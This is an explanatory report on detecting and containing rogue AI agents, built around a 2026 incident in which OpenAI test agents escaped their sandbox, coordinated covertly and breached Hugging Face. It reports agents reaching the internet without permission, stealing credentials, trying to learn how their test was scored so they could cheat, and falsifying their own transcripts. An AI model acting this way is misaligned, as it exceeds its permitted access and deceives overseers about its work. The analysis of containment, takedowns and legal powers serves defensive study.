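In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, an evaluation called ExploitGym that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out through flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. They also used that service to exchange messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

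The dates below come from the companies' own accounts, mainly OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Detection, containment and disclosure |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
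| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken over the package service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
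| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC leads OpenAI to investigate; it starts stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and realise that they may be investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts too, but nobody connected them quickly enough or gave them high enough priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The break-in also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the break-in was eventually revealed when a system that used AI to sort security alerts found a pattern among them.

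Hugging Face's investigators then asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. It needed this help because of the volume of records. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere, and the extracts skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describe the successful path as hidden among thousands of failures.

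Much of the evidence came from an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The agents had launched the attack from it, and Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs there while stopping the intrusion. Anyone who had traced the attack to that address and destroyed the machine would have harmed an uninvolved business and lost some of the best evidence, and the agents would have kept running on OpenAI's servers.

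Even with these logs, Hugging Face could not tell who was behind the attack. In its first statement, the company wondered whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without any. In fact, most of the activity came from an unreleased model that nobody had told to attack the company. OpenAI discovered the connection almost by accident. During its own investigation, it found some stolen Hugging Face credentials, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that two had already been cancelled because of the attack. An outside account and one of OpenAI's server names also appeared in both companies' evidence.

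A week passed between containment and attribution. The delay did little harm to Hugging Face, which had already removed the intruder, but more to OpenAI, whose agents kept attacking the company's own systems. On 19 July the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in the five and a half hours between the alert and when responders began to stop the tests.

OpenAI's repairs in early July also show how containment can fail when investigators misunderstand the cause. Its security team fixed the flaw it knew about and cancelled the stolen credentials, which would have been a sensible response to a human intruder. But the company then resumed the tests, and within a day agents had found another way out. OpenAI admits that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. It says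 its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging the warning signs with knowledge of what followed, which makes them easier to recognise.

The agents' motives remained partly uncertain even after investigators had read their reasoning. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many of them already had the answers and feared that the scorer would detect cheating. Some agents also worked out how to falsify their transcripts to show a different command from the one that had run. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. Investigators therefore cannot rely on an agent's transcript unless they can check it against logs the agent could not alter.

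METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the work to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had detected or handled the incident, so the dates on OpenAI's side come largely from the company's own account. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of why agents misbehave could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

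Schneier (2026) argues in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If so, the reaction would have depended on the developer's nationality, since the technical evidence at Hugging Face could have been almost identical. Knowing whose software caused the harm also does not establish whether anyone intended it. Schneier asks why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped.

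Slow disclosure can leave a victim unable to investigate. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, officials had no reason to search their logs for this intrusion or check whether the agent had left anything behind. Organisations often delete old logs, so a victim who hears late may never find out what the intruder did. Hugging Face could start investigating at once because it detected its own intruder.

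### What officials do when they don't know the culprit

RAND, a US research organisation, has tested how governments might handle this uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as senior US national security officials and had two hours to advise the president. Of the 50 players across the four groups, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One group consisted mostly of junior analysts.

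In the first turn, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Similar attacks are under way worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, they get confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate or reveal what they want.

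The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, particularly around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading. The United States could hardly ask China for close cooperation while mobilising against it, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the response needed a week later.

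When the players did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive and disruptive measures to prevent them. They considered shutting down vulnerable machines on a large scale, but did not know which ones were most at risk, whether the government could switch them off or what the wider effects would be. In the second turn, their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can damage electronics.

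The players also looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The label fits stronger defences better than isolation. Isolating a data centre may be right whether the culprit is China or an AI, but it would needlessly disrupt the other tenants if the data centre was never compromised.

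The role-play had no control group that knew the culprit from the start, so we can't tell how much the uncertainty changed the players' choices. We also can't tell how often real officials would make the same choices. RAND analysts decided from their notes which issues had mattered most, and the team made small changes to the scenario between runs. The players probably knew the exercise was about advanced AI, which may have made them suspect an AI sooner than they would in a real crisis.

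A role-play can reveal problems that a plan has missed, even with a single group of players. The conflict over China follows from the responses themselves, however many players noticed it. But the exercise could not test whether investigators would identify a rogue AI within a week, because the organisers gave players the answer. RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to attribute the attack quickly. It could learn more by giving some groups evidence against China and others evidence of a rogue AI, then comparing their responses.

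*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three RAND sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 players acting as cabinet ministers. Players knew from the start that criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had supported, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and made its weights public, so the government could no longer limit the danger by putting pressure on one company.

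The officials were slow to decide what to do even after they knew that criminals were responsible. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to one or were a more routine problem. They also could not independently judge how dangerous the model was, and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project.

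The two scenarios posed different questions, so they don't show that Americans worry about culprits and Europeans about thresholds. Players in both wanted governments to be able to analyse AI systems quickly, and recognised that this would require information from private companies. The July incident supports this view. Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail, but only OpenAI had the records that explained it, and for several days OpenAI did not know that it should check them.

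## Cleaning, blocking and seizing systems remotely

Investigators can often act against a threat remotely once they know which machines, accounts or addresses it depends on. Some remote operations have removed malicious code from thousands of computers with no reported damage, but others have disrupted millions of computers and websites that posed no threat.

### How the remote measures work

Revoking credentials means cancelling the passwords, keys or tokens that an intruder uses. The service that issued a key marks it invalid and refuses later requests that use it. This takes seconds and affects only the programs and people that rely on that key. But some tokens keep working until they expire, because other services accept them without checking with the issuer. Responders also can't cancel credentials they don't know about, which is why the agent in the scenario by Colgan and colleagues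 was so hard to lock out.

Seizing a domain cuts malware off from its operator. Malware often finds the operator's server by looking up a domain name in the internet's address directory. A court can order the company that manages the name to point it at a server run by the police, so infected machines contact the police instead. This doesn't work if the malware contacts a numerical address directly. It is harder if the malware generates new names every day, because the authorities have to work out the names in advance and block them all.

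Security researchers call this kind of redirection sinkholing. The harmless server sends no commands but records which machines contact it, and internet providers can use the records to warn the owners. The botnet's operator may regain control if they find another way to reach the machines.

Sality, a botnet active since 2003, had no central server to replace. Like Gameover Zeus, it relayed commands between infected machines. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, describes how the security company CrowdStrike used this design against the botnet on 31 August 2026 and cut off more than 15,000 infected computers. One of its researchers called this the company's most complex botnet takedown. At its peak, Sality gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles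 global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Investigators have linked more than 11 million internet addresses to it, partly because a machine's address can change many times, so address counts can greatly exaggerate a botnet's size.

Deleting malicious code goes further than the other measures because it changes other people's computers. Responders usually send the delete command through the malware itself, which already accepts remote instructions. If the command works, it removes that malware from the machine.

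### Rule 41 and the FBI's clean-ups

In the United States, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure normally allows a judge to authorise searches in only one district, which is impractical when infected computers are spread across the country. Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) has allowed a single warrant to cover remote searches of damaged computers in five or more districts when investigators are looking into a violation of the federal law against damaging computers. That law defines damage broadly enough to include installing malware.

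The FBI used this rule in 2021 to remove web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. On 2 March, Microsoft had disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state were exploiting previously unknown flaws in its Exchange email software. Server owners removed thousands of web shells that month, but hundreds remained. In an affidavit released with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the FBI argued that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to act, because the shells were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill to remove them.

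The FBI planned to copy each shell as evidence and then send it a command to delete itself. It had tested the command on one of its own servers, where nothing else was affected, and had briefed an outside expert. The warrant listed the exact location of every shell and forbade agents to copy other content or change how the servers worked. Agents had 14 days from 9 April to act and could delay telling the owners for up to 30 days, in case publicity prompted the hackers to alter the shells first. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April. The FBI then set out to email the owners or ask their internet providers to pass on the message.

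The operation removed hundreds of shells but did not repair the flaws or look for other malware, as the Justice Department (2021) acknowledged. An intruder could have broken into an unpatched server again the next day. A fuller clean-up would have protected the owners better, but agents would have had to search private email servers for anything suspicious, with more risk of breaking something.

The removal of PlugX, announced in January 2025, took much longer. The FBI says that Mustang Panda, a hacking group paid by the Chinese government, used this malware to steal files. The version the FBI removed spread through USB drives and contacted a single IP address. French police had gained access to the server at that address, and the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the FBI tested the command and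 found that it did not affect legitimate files. Whenever an infected computer contacted the server, investigators checked whether the computer was in the United States and, if so, sent the command.

The FBI obtained its first warrant on 28 August 2024 and renewed it every two weeks. By the time the ninth and last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. The court let the FBI delay notifying the computers' owners until 11 January so that the hackers would not learn of the operation and change the malware. Internet providers then passed the notices to their customers.

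At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. One machine can have several addresses, so the FBI may have reached more than a tenth of the infected machines, but its December affidavit acknowledged that many were still infected. The command also could not reach copies on unplugged USB drives, a limitation that SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* had described before the operation began. Sekoia, the French security company that discovered the command could be used this way, also proposed running new code on infected computers to clean any attached drives. That would have removed more copies, but new code could malfunction on thousands of people's computers in ways that a simple built-in command would not.

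Other countries chose which of their networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that this part of the campaign sent 59,475 clean-up commands to 5,539 addresses. Several computers can share an address, and an infected drive can put the malware back on a clean computer, so neither figure is a count of cleaned computers.

The FBI has also prepared for such operations by studying infected computers with their owners' permission. It did this with Snake, malware used by the hacking group Turla, before asking for a warrant to disable the malware remotely, according to another affidavit published by the Justice Department.

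Most of what we know about these operations comes from the agencies that ran them. Many owners did not know their computers were infected, so they might not have linked a later fault to the FBI. Still, the published tests and narrow warrants are good reasons to think any damage was small.

The legal basis for these operations is less secure than the technical basis. Rule 41 allows agents to search computers and to seize or copy information, but does not mention deleting it. The FBI treated deletion as part of the seizure, and judges agreed without hearing from the computers' owners, who learned of the searches only afterwards.

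The rule may also be poorly suited to a rogue AI. It would probably cover computers that an agent broke into, but not servers that the agent's operator legitimately leased, since nobody has damaged those without authorisation. If no person intended or knew about the agent's actions, prosecutors might struggle to show that anyone committed the underlying offence.

Courts can approve these operations quickly. In the PlugX case, the FBI agent swore the affidavit by telephone. But 38 days passed between Microsoft's disclosure of the Exchange flaws and the start of the warrant, during which investigators had to find the web shells, wait to see which ones the owners removed, and test the command. That delay was tolerable for web shells on known servers, but it would have been far too long for a threat that doubled every few hours.

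### The takedowns of 2026

The most recent large takedown became public on 12 November 2026 and was part of Operation Endgame, a multinational campaign against malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to a network. Europol and nine countries acted against three malware families, Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC, and found 6.4 million stolen credentials (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). They also seized 235 servers (Zorz, 2026, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*).

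Gootloader's operators broke into ordinary websites, pushed them up the search results and used them to infect visitors. They then sold access to the infected computers. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018 and about $28.8 million in losses from ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims.

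The authorities seized 218 domains and removed malicious code from 681 websites, according to the Dutch police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). In the United States, the FBI cleaned more than 100 servers with court authorisation. If the police had seized only the domains, the operators could have directed the hijacked websites to new domains. Cleaning a few hundred websites was also much easier than cleaning 25,000 computers, but it did not help people whose computers were already infected. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, is helping internet providers find and warn them.

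In March, the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure behind four botnets that had taken over more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). Unless the owners repair the devices, another criminal can hijack them.

### Operations that harmed bystanders

In June 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order against No-IP, a company that gives home computers and small servers names that stay the same when their numerical addresses change. Criminals were using about 18,000 of these names to control malware. The order gave Microsoft control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains, and Microsoft planned to block the malicious names while passing on all other traffic. But its servers failed to handle the legitimate traffic properly, and No-IP estimated that about 4 million names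 belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned the domains within days.

The operation disrupted real attackers. Kaspersky said the operation had affected at least a quarter of the sophisticated hacking groups it was tracking. But if No-IP's estimate is right, fewer than one in 200 of the names that failed were malicious. No-IP also said Microsoft had never asked it to remove the malicious names. Such a request might have achieved much the same result without an outage. The court heard only Microsoft's side before granting the order.

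In 2008 the US military disabled an online forum that officials believed extremists were using to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq. The CIA and the Saudi government had secretly set up the forum to gather intelligence, and the CIA objected to losing it. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the operation had accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. The forum depended on systems that other people were also using.

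The Welchia worm appeared in August 2003. Its unknown author designed it to enter Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, delete Blaster, install Microsoft's patch and spread to other computers. It removed many copies of Blaster, but it flooded networks with traffic as it searched for more computers, and it restarted machines without their owners' permission. It congested the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and in September the State Department had to shut down its network for nine hours to remove it. The author had programmed the worm to delete itself in 2004 but had no way of recalling it before then.

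CrowdStrike caused a much larger failure on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty update for its security software to all its customers at once. The new detection rules referred to a 21st piece of input, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's automated checks had missed the error because of a bug.

Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the fix. Staff had to repair them by hand, often over several days.

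### Why some operations stayed on target

The FBI's operations acted on individual copies of the malware, which did nothing useful for the owners of the infected computers. Microsoft and the US military acted on domains and servers that many other people also used. Before acting on a shared system, responders need to confirm that the target is malicious and find out what else depends on the system. The company that runs it is usually the best source. Responders may have good reasons not to tell the company, such as a risk that it will warn the attackers, but they should then expect to miss some of those dependencies.

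Microsoft planned to let all legitimate traffic through, but the plan failed because the servers it relied on could not do this for millions of names. CrowdStrike relied on a checking program that did not work as intended. The FBI did a better test by running the actual deletion command on a real server, although a single server cannot represent every configuration.

The PlugX clean-up had a further safeguard, perhaps by accident. Infected computers contacted the server gradually, so a faulty command would have damaged only some of them before anyone could stop it. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage in the same way by releasing its update in stages. If it had sent the update to 1% of its customers' computers and waited an hour, it might have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages.

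Waiting an hour lets a real attack spread further, but the extra spread is easy to estimate. A threat that doubles every six hours grows by about 12% in one hour, which is usually worth accepting to find out whether the remedy crashes computers. A threat that doubles every ten minutes would grow 64-fold in that hour, so responders would need a remedy they had tested before the attack.

Legal authority did not distinguish the careful operations from the harmful ones. Microsoft had a court order, and CrowdStrike had its customers' consent. Welchia's author had neither, but legal approval would not have reduced the network congestion the worm caused. Reversing the original action also did not always undo the harm. No-IP's customers recovered once the company regained its domains and the corrected records had spread, but withdrawing CrowdStrike's update did not restart the computers it had crashed.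 Responders should therefore judge whether a measure is reversible by how long the affected people would take to recover, rather than by how quickly someone can cancel it.

### AI tools that hunt a rogue AI

PlugX accepted a deletion command, but a rogue AI might not. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND researcher Vermeer (2025) considers sending other AI systems after it. The paper examines only an extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world or is likely to, and poses an imminent, catastrophic danger to people and to the continuity of the US government.

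One proposal is "digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to another RAND researcher, Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to break into computers, then change themselves quickly enough to survive there. Vermeer would prefer to include a kill switch but treats it as optional, because recovery might matter less in such an emergency and the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

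The other proposal is a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It would need to defeat an opponent that adapts, while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible, since restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it too weak to win. But the hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions.

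Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the paper's other two options, nuclear electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet. Those are weak alternatives, though, and Vermeer calls the tools highly speculative. Welchia is probably the closest thing to a real trial, and it suggests that the vermin would be especially harmful. It slowed networks as a side effect, whereas the vermin would consume computing power on purpose. Much of that power would belong to hospitals, utilities and other bystanders whose machines the rogue AI had entered or might enter later.

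The proposal also assumes that the tools could get into the same machines as the rogue AI. Vermeer argues that the necessary hacking ability would exist because the rogue AI would already have it. But an intruder can close the flaw it used to get in, as Welchia did, and Vermeer acknowledges that the vermin would work only if the rogue AI had not protected its machines in a similar way. Vermeer also calls the vermin a tool and defines tool AI as narrow systems with little or no agency, but a program that spreads by itself and keeps rewriting its own code to survive would be hard to keep within those limits.

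Hunters would also have to delete copies faster than the system makes them. If the number of copies doubles every d hours without interference, each copy makes another about every 1.44d hours on average (d divided by ln 2). The total falls only if hunters find and delete the average copy sooner than that. If the number doubled every hour, roughly the fastest rate one could extrapolate from the laboratory tests of self-replication, they would have about 87 minutes. If it doubled every three days, they would have more than four days. A few dormant copies could still restart the growth after the hunters stopped looking.

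A more modest version would run only on networks whose owners had agreed to it. It could look for signs of a rogue AI, isolate the affected machines and ask a person before deleting anything important. This would be much like existing security software, and it would do nothing about the rogue AI on other networks. But it would not need to break into anyone's computers or spread by itself, so a mistake would be easier to contain. CrowdStrike's failure showed that even software installed with the owners' consent can do enormous damage if every copy acts at once.

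### Japan's system of prior approval

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law that allows the authorities to enter and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks before the attacks do major harm. The police normally carry out these operations, but the prime minister can also order the armed forces to take part against especially sophisticated and organised attacks from abroad that threaten the government or critical infrastructure. Many of the servers will be in other countries, which raises separate questions about sovereignty.

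The police and armed forces must get approval from an independent oversight commission before they act. If there is no time, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards. The commission also oversees a new power to collect data about internet traffic that enters, leaves or passes through Japan, to detect attacks. The authorities may analyse technical details such as internet addresses, but not the content of messages, and the power does not cover traffic that stays within Japan.

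Japan is bringing the law into force in stages. The powers to disable servers had to take effect within 18 months of promulgation, by late November 2026. The government has 30 months from promulgation, until late November 2027, to start using communications data. Until it does, the authorities may have the power to disable a hostile server but lack the main new source of information for finding it.

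A standing commission can build up technical knowledge and learn from earlier operations, an advantage over the American system, in which a different judge may hear each application. The judge in the No-IP case approved a plan that sounded precise, and had little reason to ask whether Microsoft's servers could handle the traffic. A commission that had seen such a failure could require a load test or a staged start next time. It could also ask whether the hostile server belongs to another victim.

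The exception for urgent cases could weaken this safeguard. Automated attacks are nearly always urgent, so the police might routinely notify the commission only afterwards. Reviewing an operation later can discourage carelessness, but it does not help people whose service has already failed. The commission could avoid some of this by approving particular measures before any attack, such as a tested command that deletes a known type of malware from a limited number of machines per hour. The police could then act within minutes and would need fresh approval only for new measures.

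## Raids on data centres and the risk to bystanders

Remote measures work only on machines that outsiders can reach and command. A team inside the building can also unplug the network cables of particular racks and leave the power on, which stops a program's traffic but preserves the contents of memory. It can copy disks, remove machines that may hold dormant copies, and check that a server is off even if an agent is sending false reports to everyone outside. Police with a warrant can do all this against the operator's wishes.

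Raids are slow. If a team needs 12 hours to get a court order, travel and enter, a threat that doubles every six hours will be four times larger by then, and one that doubles every hour will be about 4,000 times larger. Raids make most sense when the threat depends on one place, such as a botnet's command server, a model that needs a particular cluster of processors, or a hosting company that refuses to cooperate.

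### What a team needs before it goes in

Investigators can trace an internet address to whoever registered it, but this may not reveal which building the server is in. BGH (2023), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, describes how the operators of CyberBunker, a German data centre, registered most of their addresses to a Dutch shell company and hinted on their website that the servers were in the Netherlands. Police can also raid the wrong building even when they have the right street address. In 2017 an FBI team looking for a suspected gang member near Atlanta broke into another family's home, apparently because an agent's satellite navigation had led them there.

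Finding the right machines in a data centre is often hard. One rack may hold several customers' equipment, and one customer may have equipment in several racks. In a cloud data centre, software moves customers' programs between physical machines, so a customer may have no fixed server. The raid team needs the operator's current records of which hardware serves which customer, and engineers who can read them. If the operator is a suspect, the records may be false, and the engineers will have to trace connections themselves, which delays the raid.

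### Teams that already exist

The FBI's Cyber Action Team was formed in 2005, has 65 core members and can reach almost any part of the world within hours, according to OODA Loop's *FBI Flies 65-Strong Cyber Action Team Across Globe To Fight Hackers*. The FBI describes it as a technical investigative team that helps with the most complex intrusions. The team's chief, Scott Ledford, told Federal News Network that it often works on site with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

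A 2016 presidential directive puts the FBI in charge of the "threat response" to significant cyber incidents. As the Congressional Research Service's *Justice Department's Role in Cyber Incident Response* explains, this includes investigating at the victim's site, finding out who is responsible and acting to reduce the immediate threat. But the directive only divides work between agencies; it gives agents no new power over private owners. Agents usually come to help a victim who wants them there. To enter an unwilling operator's building, they would need a warrant unless there was an emergency.

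The EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams have even less authority. Twelve countries take part, according to *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security* (2025), a leaflet from PESCO, the EU's framework for defence cooperation. The teams assist governments and institutions that ask for help, and have no police powers. In October 2024 a team went to Moldova at the request of the country's cybersecurity service. It looked for weaknesses in government services and monitored their security during an election and a referendum, according to Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT (2024).

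A team of 8 to 12 experts was also due to help Ukraine in February 2022. The participating countries activated it on 22 February but postponed its physical deployment when Russia invaded two days later, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. Experts can't do on-site work where it is too dangerous to send them.

None of these teams was set up to seize a data centre from its operator. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) urge the United States to prepare dedicated teams and place resources in advance in case a malicious AI escapes human control, which they think will need legislation. They also warn that even physical force may stop working once such a system can copy itself and secure its own computing power. If they are right, a raid team would be most useful in the first hours or days, when it is least likely to have a warrant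 and a floor plan.

### Two quick seizures in Dallas and Virginia

At 6 a.m. on 2 April 2009, FBI agents raided Core IP Networks in Dallas and apparently took every server there. *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009) reports that the equipment belonged to about 50 businesses. Some were phone companies, and in parts of the country the raid reportedly disrupted the service that tells emergency operators where a caller is. The FBI warned that restoring the servers could take several days. Three weeks earlier, in the same investigation, agents had emptied another Dallas data centre, whose owner told Data Center Knowledge that it had more than 300 customers.

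The investigation concerned fraud against telephone companies. An FBI spokesman argued that the machines were interconnected, so evidence about one company might be on another's equipment. The lead agent added in an affidavit that nobody could bring to the site all the manuals and specialised equipment needed for a thorough search. Both arguments have some merit, but together they would justify emptying almost any shared data centre.

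One of the customers, Liquid Motors, managed inventory for car dealers. It had duplicate servers and a generator that could run for thirty days, but everything was in the same building, so the raid put it out of business. The company asked a federal court to order its servers returned. *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI* (Zetter, 2009) reports that the judge refused after hearing from the lead agent without the company present. The agent acknowledged that Liquid Motors was not under investigation but thought others might have used its equipment for fraud.

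After a ten-week trial, a jury convicted Core IP's owner, Matthew Simpson, of conspiracy, obstruction of justice and two other offences, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, according to Judge Graves's 2014 appeal opinion in *United States v. Simpson*. The appeals court reversed one conviction, but in 2015 it upheld a new sentence of two consecutive 20-year terms, in an opinion by Judge Owen. *Nineteen indicted in massive cybercrime conspiracy* (2010) recalls that many bloggers and civil libertarians had taken Simpson for an innocent businessman.

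Simpson's obstruction conviction helps justify the FBI's secrecy. He had deleted his messages with a co-conspirator after learning that agents had searched that man's home and offices. If agents had asked Simpson to help them find the right servers, he might have destroyed more evidence. But his guilt does not show that agents needed to take the servers of about 50 customers or keep them for days.

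On 21 June 2011, FBI agents raided a data centre in Reston, Virginia, where DigitalOne, a small Swiss hosting company, leased space. The company said the agents had come for three servers but also took 59 unrelated ones (Schwartz, 2011, *Are You Ready For An FBI Server Takedown?*). They returned the 59 within 24 hours. But DigitalOne's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the raid had also affected cable connections and the company's backup system, and that the websites of at least 120 companies were still down after 35 hours (*FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites*, 2011). Many of those companies were themselves hosts with hundreds or thousands of smaller customers.

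DigitalOne said it had given the FBI enough information to identify the right servers. Its chief executive suspected that agents had mistaken an enclosure containing many servers for a single one, according to The New York Times' *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline* (2011). DigitalOne had no staff in the building and heard about the raid three hours after it began. If the agents did make that mistake, a technician on site could have prevented most of the damage.

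The details are uncertain because nearly all of them come from the company, and its accounts changed. It first said agents had taken whole racks, but later told a customer they had taken a single enclosure of 16 servers, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011). The FBI declined to comment. When the activist Aaron Swartz requested its records, the FBI said it could find none, according to letters published in Swartz (2011), *Instapaper raid*.

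No conviction can be clearly linked to the Virginia raid. The day after the raid, the Department of Justice announced charges against two Latvians in an operation against sellers of fake security software. Another defendant in that operation later received 48 months in prison. The FBI did not confirm that the raid was part of the operation, and an unnamed source told The New York Times that agents were after a hacking group called LulzSec.

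Pinboard, a bookmarking website, lost its main database server in the raid but had a full copy on another. It was offline for several hours and ran with reduced functions for about four days, according to Pinboard's *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011). A lawyer whom Schwartz interviewed argued that hosting companies should plan for a police raid as they would for an earthquake. This is sensible advice for a business, but people who need to call an ambulance cannot choose where the phone company keeps its servers.

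### The slow raid on CyberBunker

CyberBunker occupied a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach, a small town in western Germany. It promised to keep customers online "no matter what". Its operators advertised that it hosted anything except child pornography and terrorism, but some customers used its servers to distribute child pornography. Police spent about five years preparing the operation, according to DW's *Dark web Cyberbunker trial breaks new ground* (2020).

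DW's *Darknet cybercrime servers hosted in NATO bunker* (2019) reported that more than 600 officers, including the federal police's elite unit GSG 9, took part in the operation on 26 September 2019 and seized about 200 servers. None of the suspects were in the bunker. Police made the arrests at a local restaurant and in Schwalbach, near Frankfurt, according to DatacenterDynamics. This made a fight less likely and meant that no suspect was inside to wipe the servers.

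The police emptied this data centre too, but apparently did much less harm to innocent customers. The trial court calculated that about 84% of customers used their servers to commit or support crimes. The true share may be higher, since a year after the raid investigators told DW they had yet to find any lawful content.

CyberBunker's customers were very different from Core IP's, which explains much of the contrast between the two raids. Core IP's customers in Dallas would still have been innocent after five more years of investigation, but agents could have learned which servers to copy on site and which to leave alone. In Germany, the investigation gave police good grounds to believe that almost nothing in the building deserved protection.

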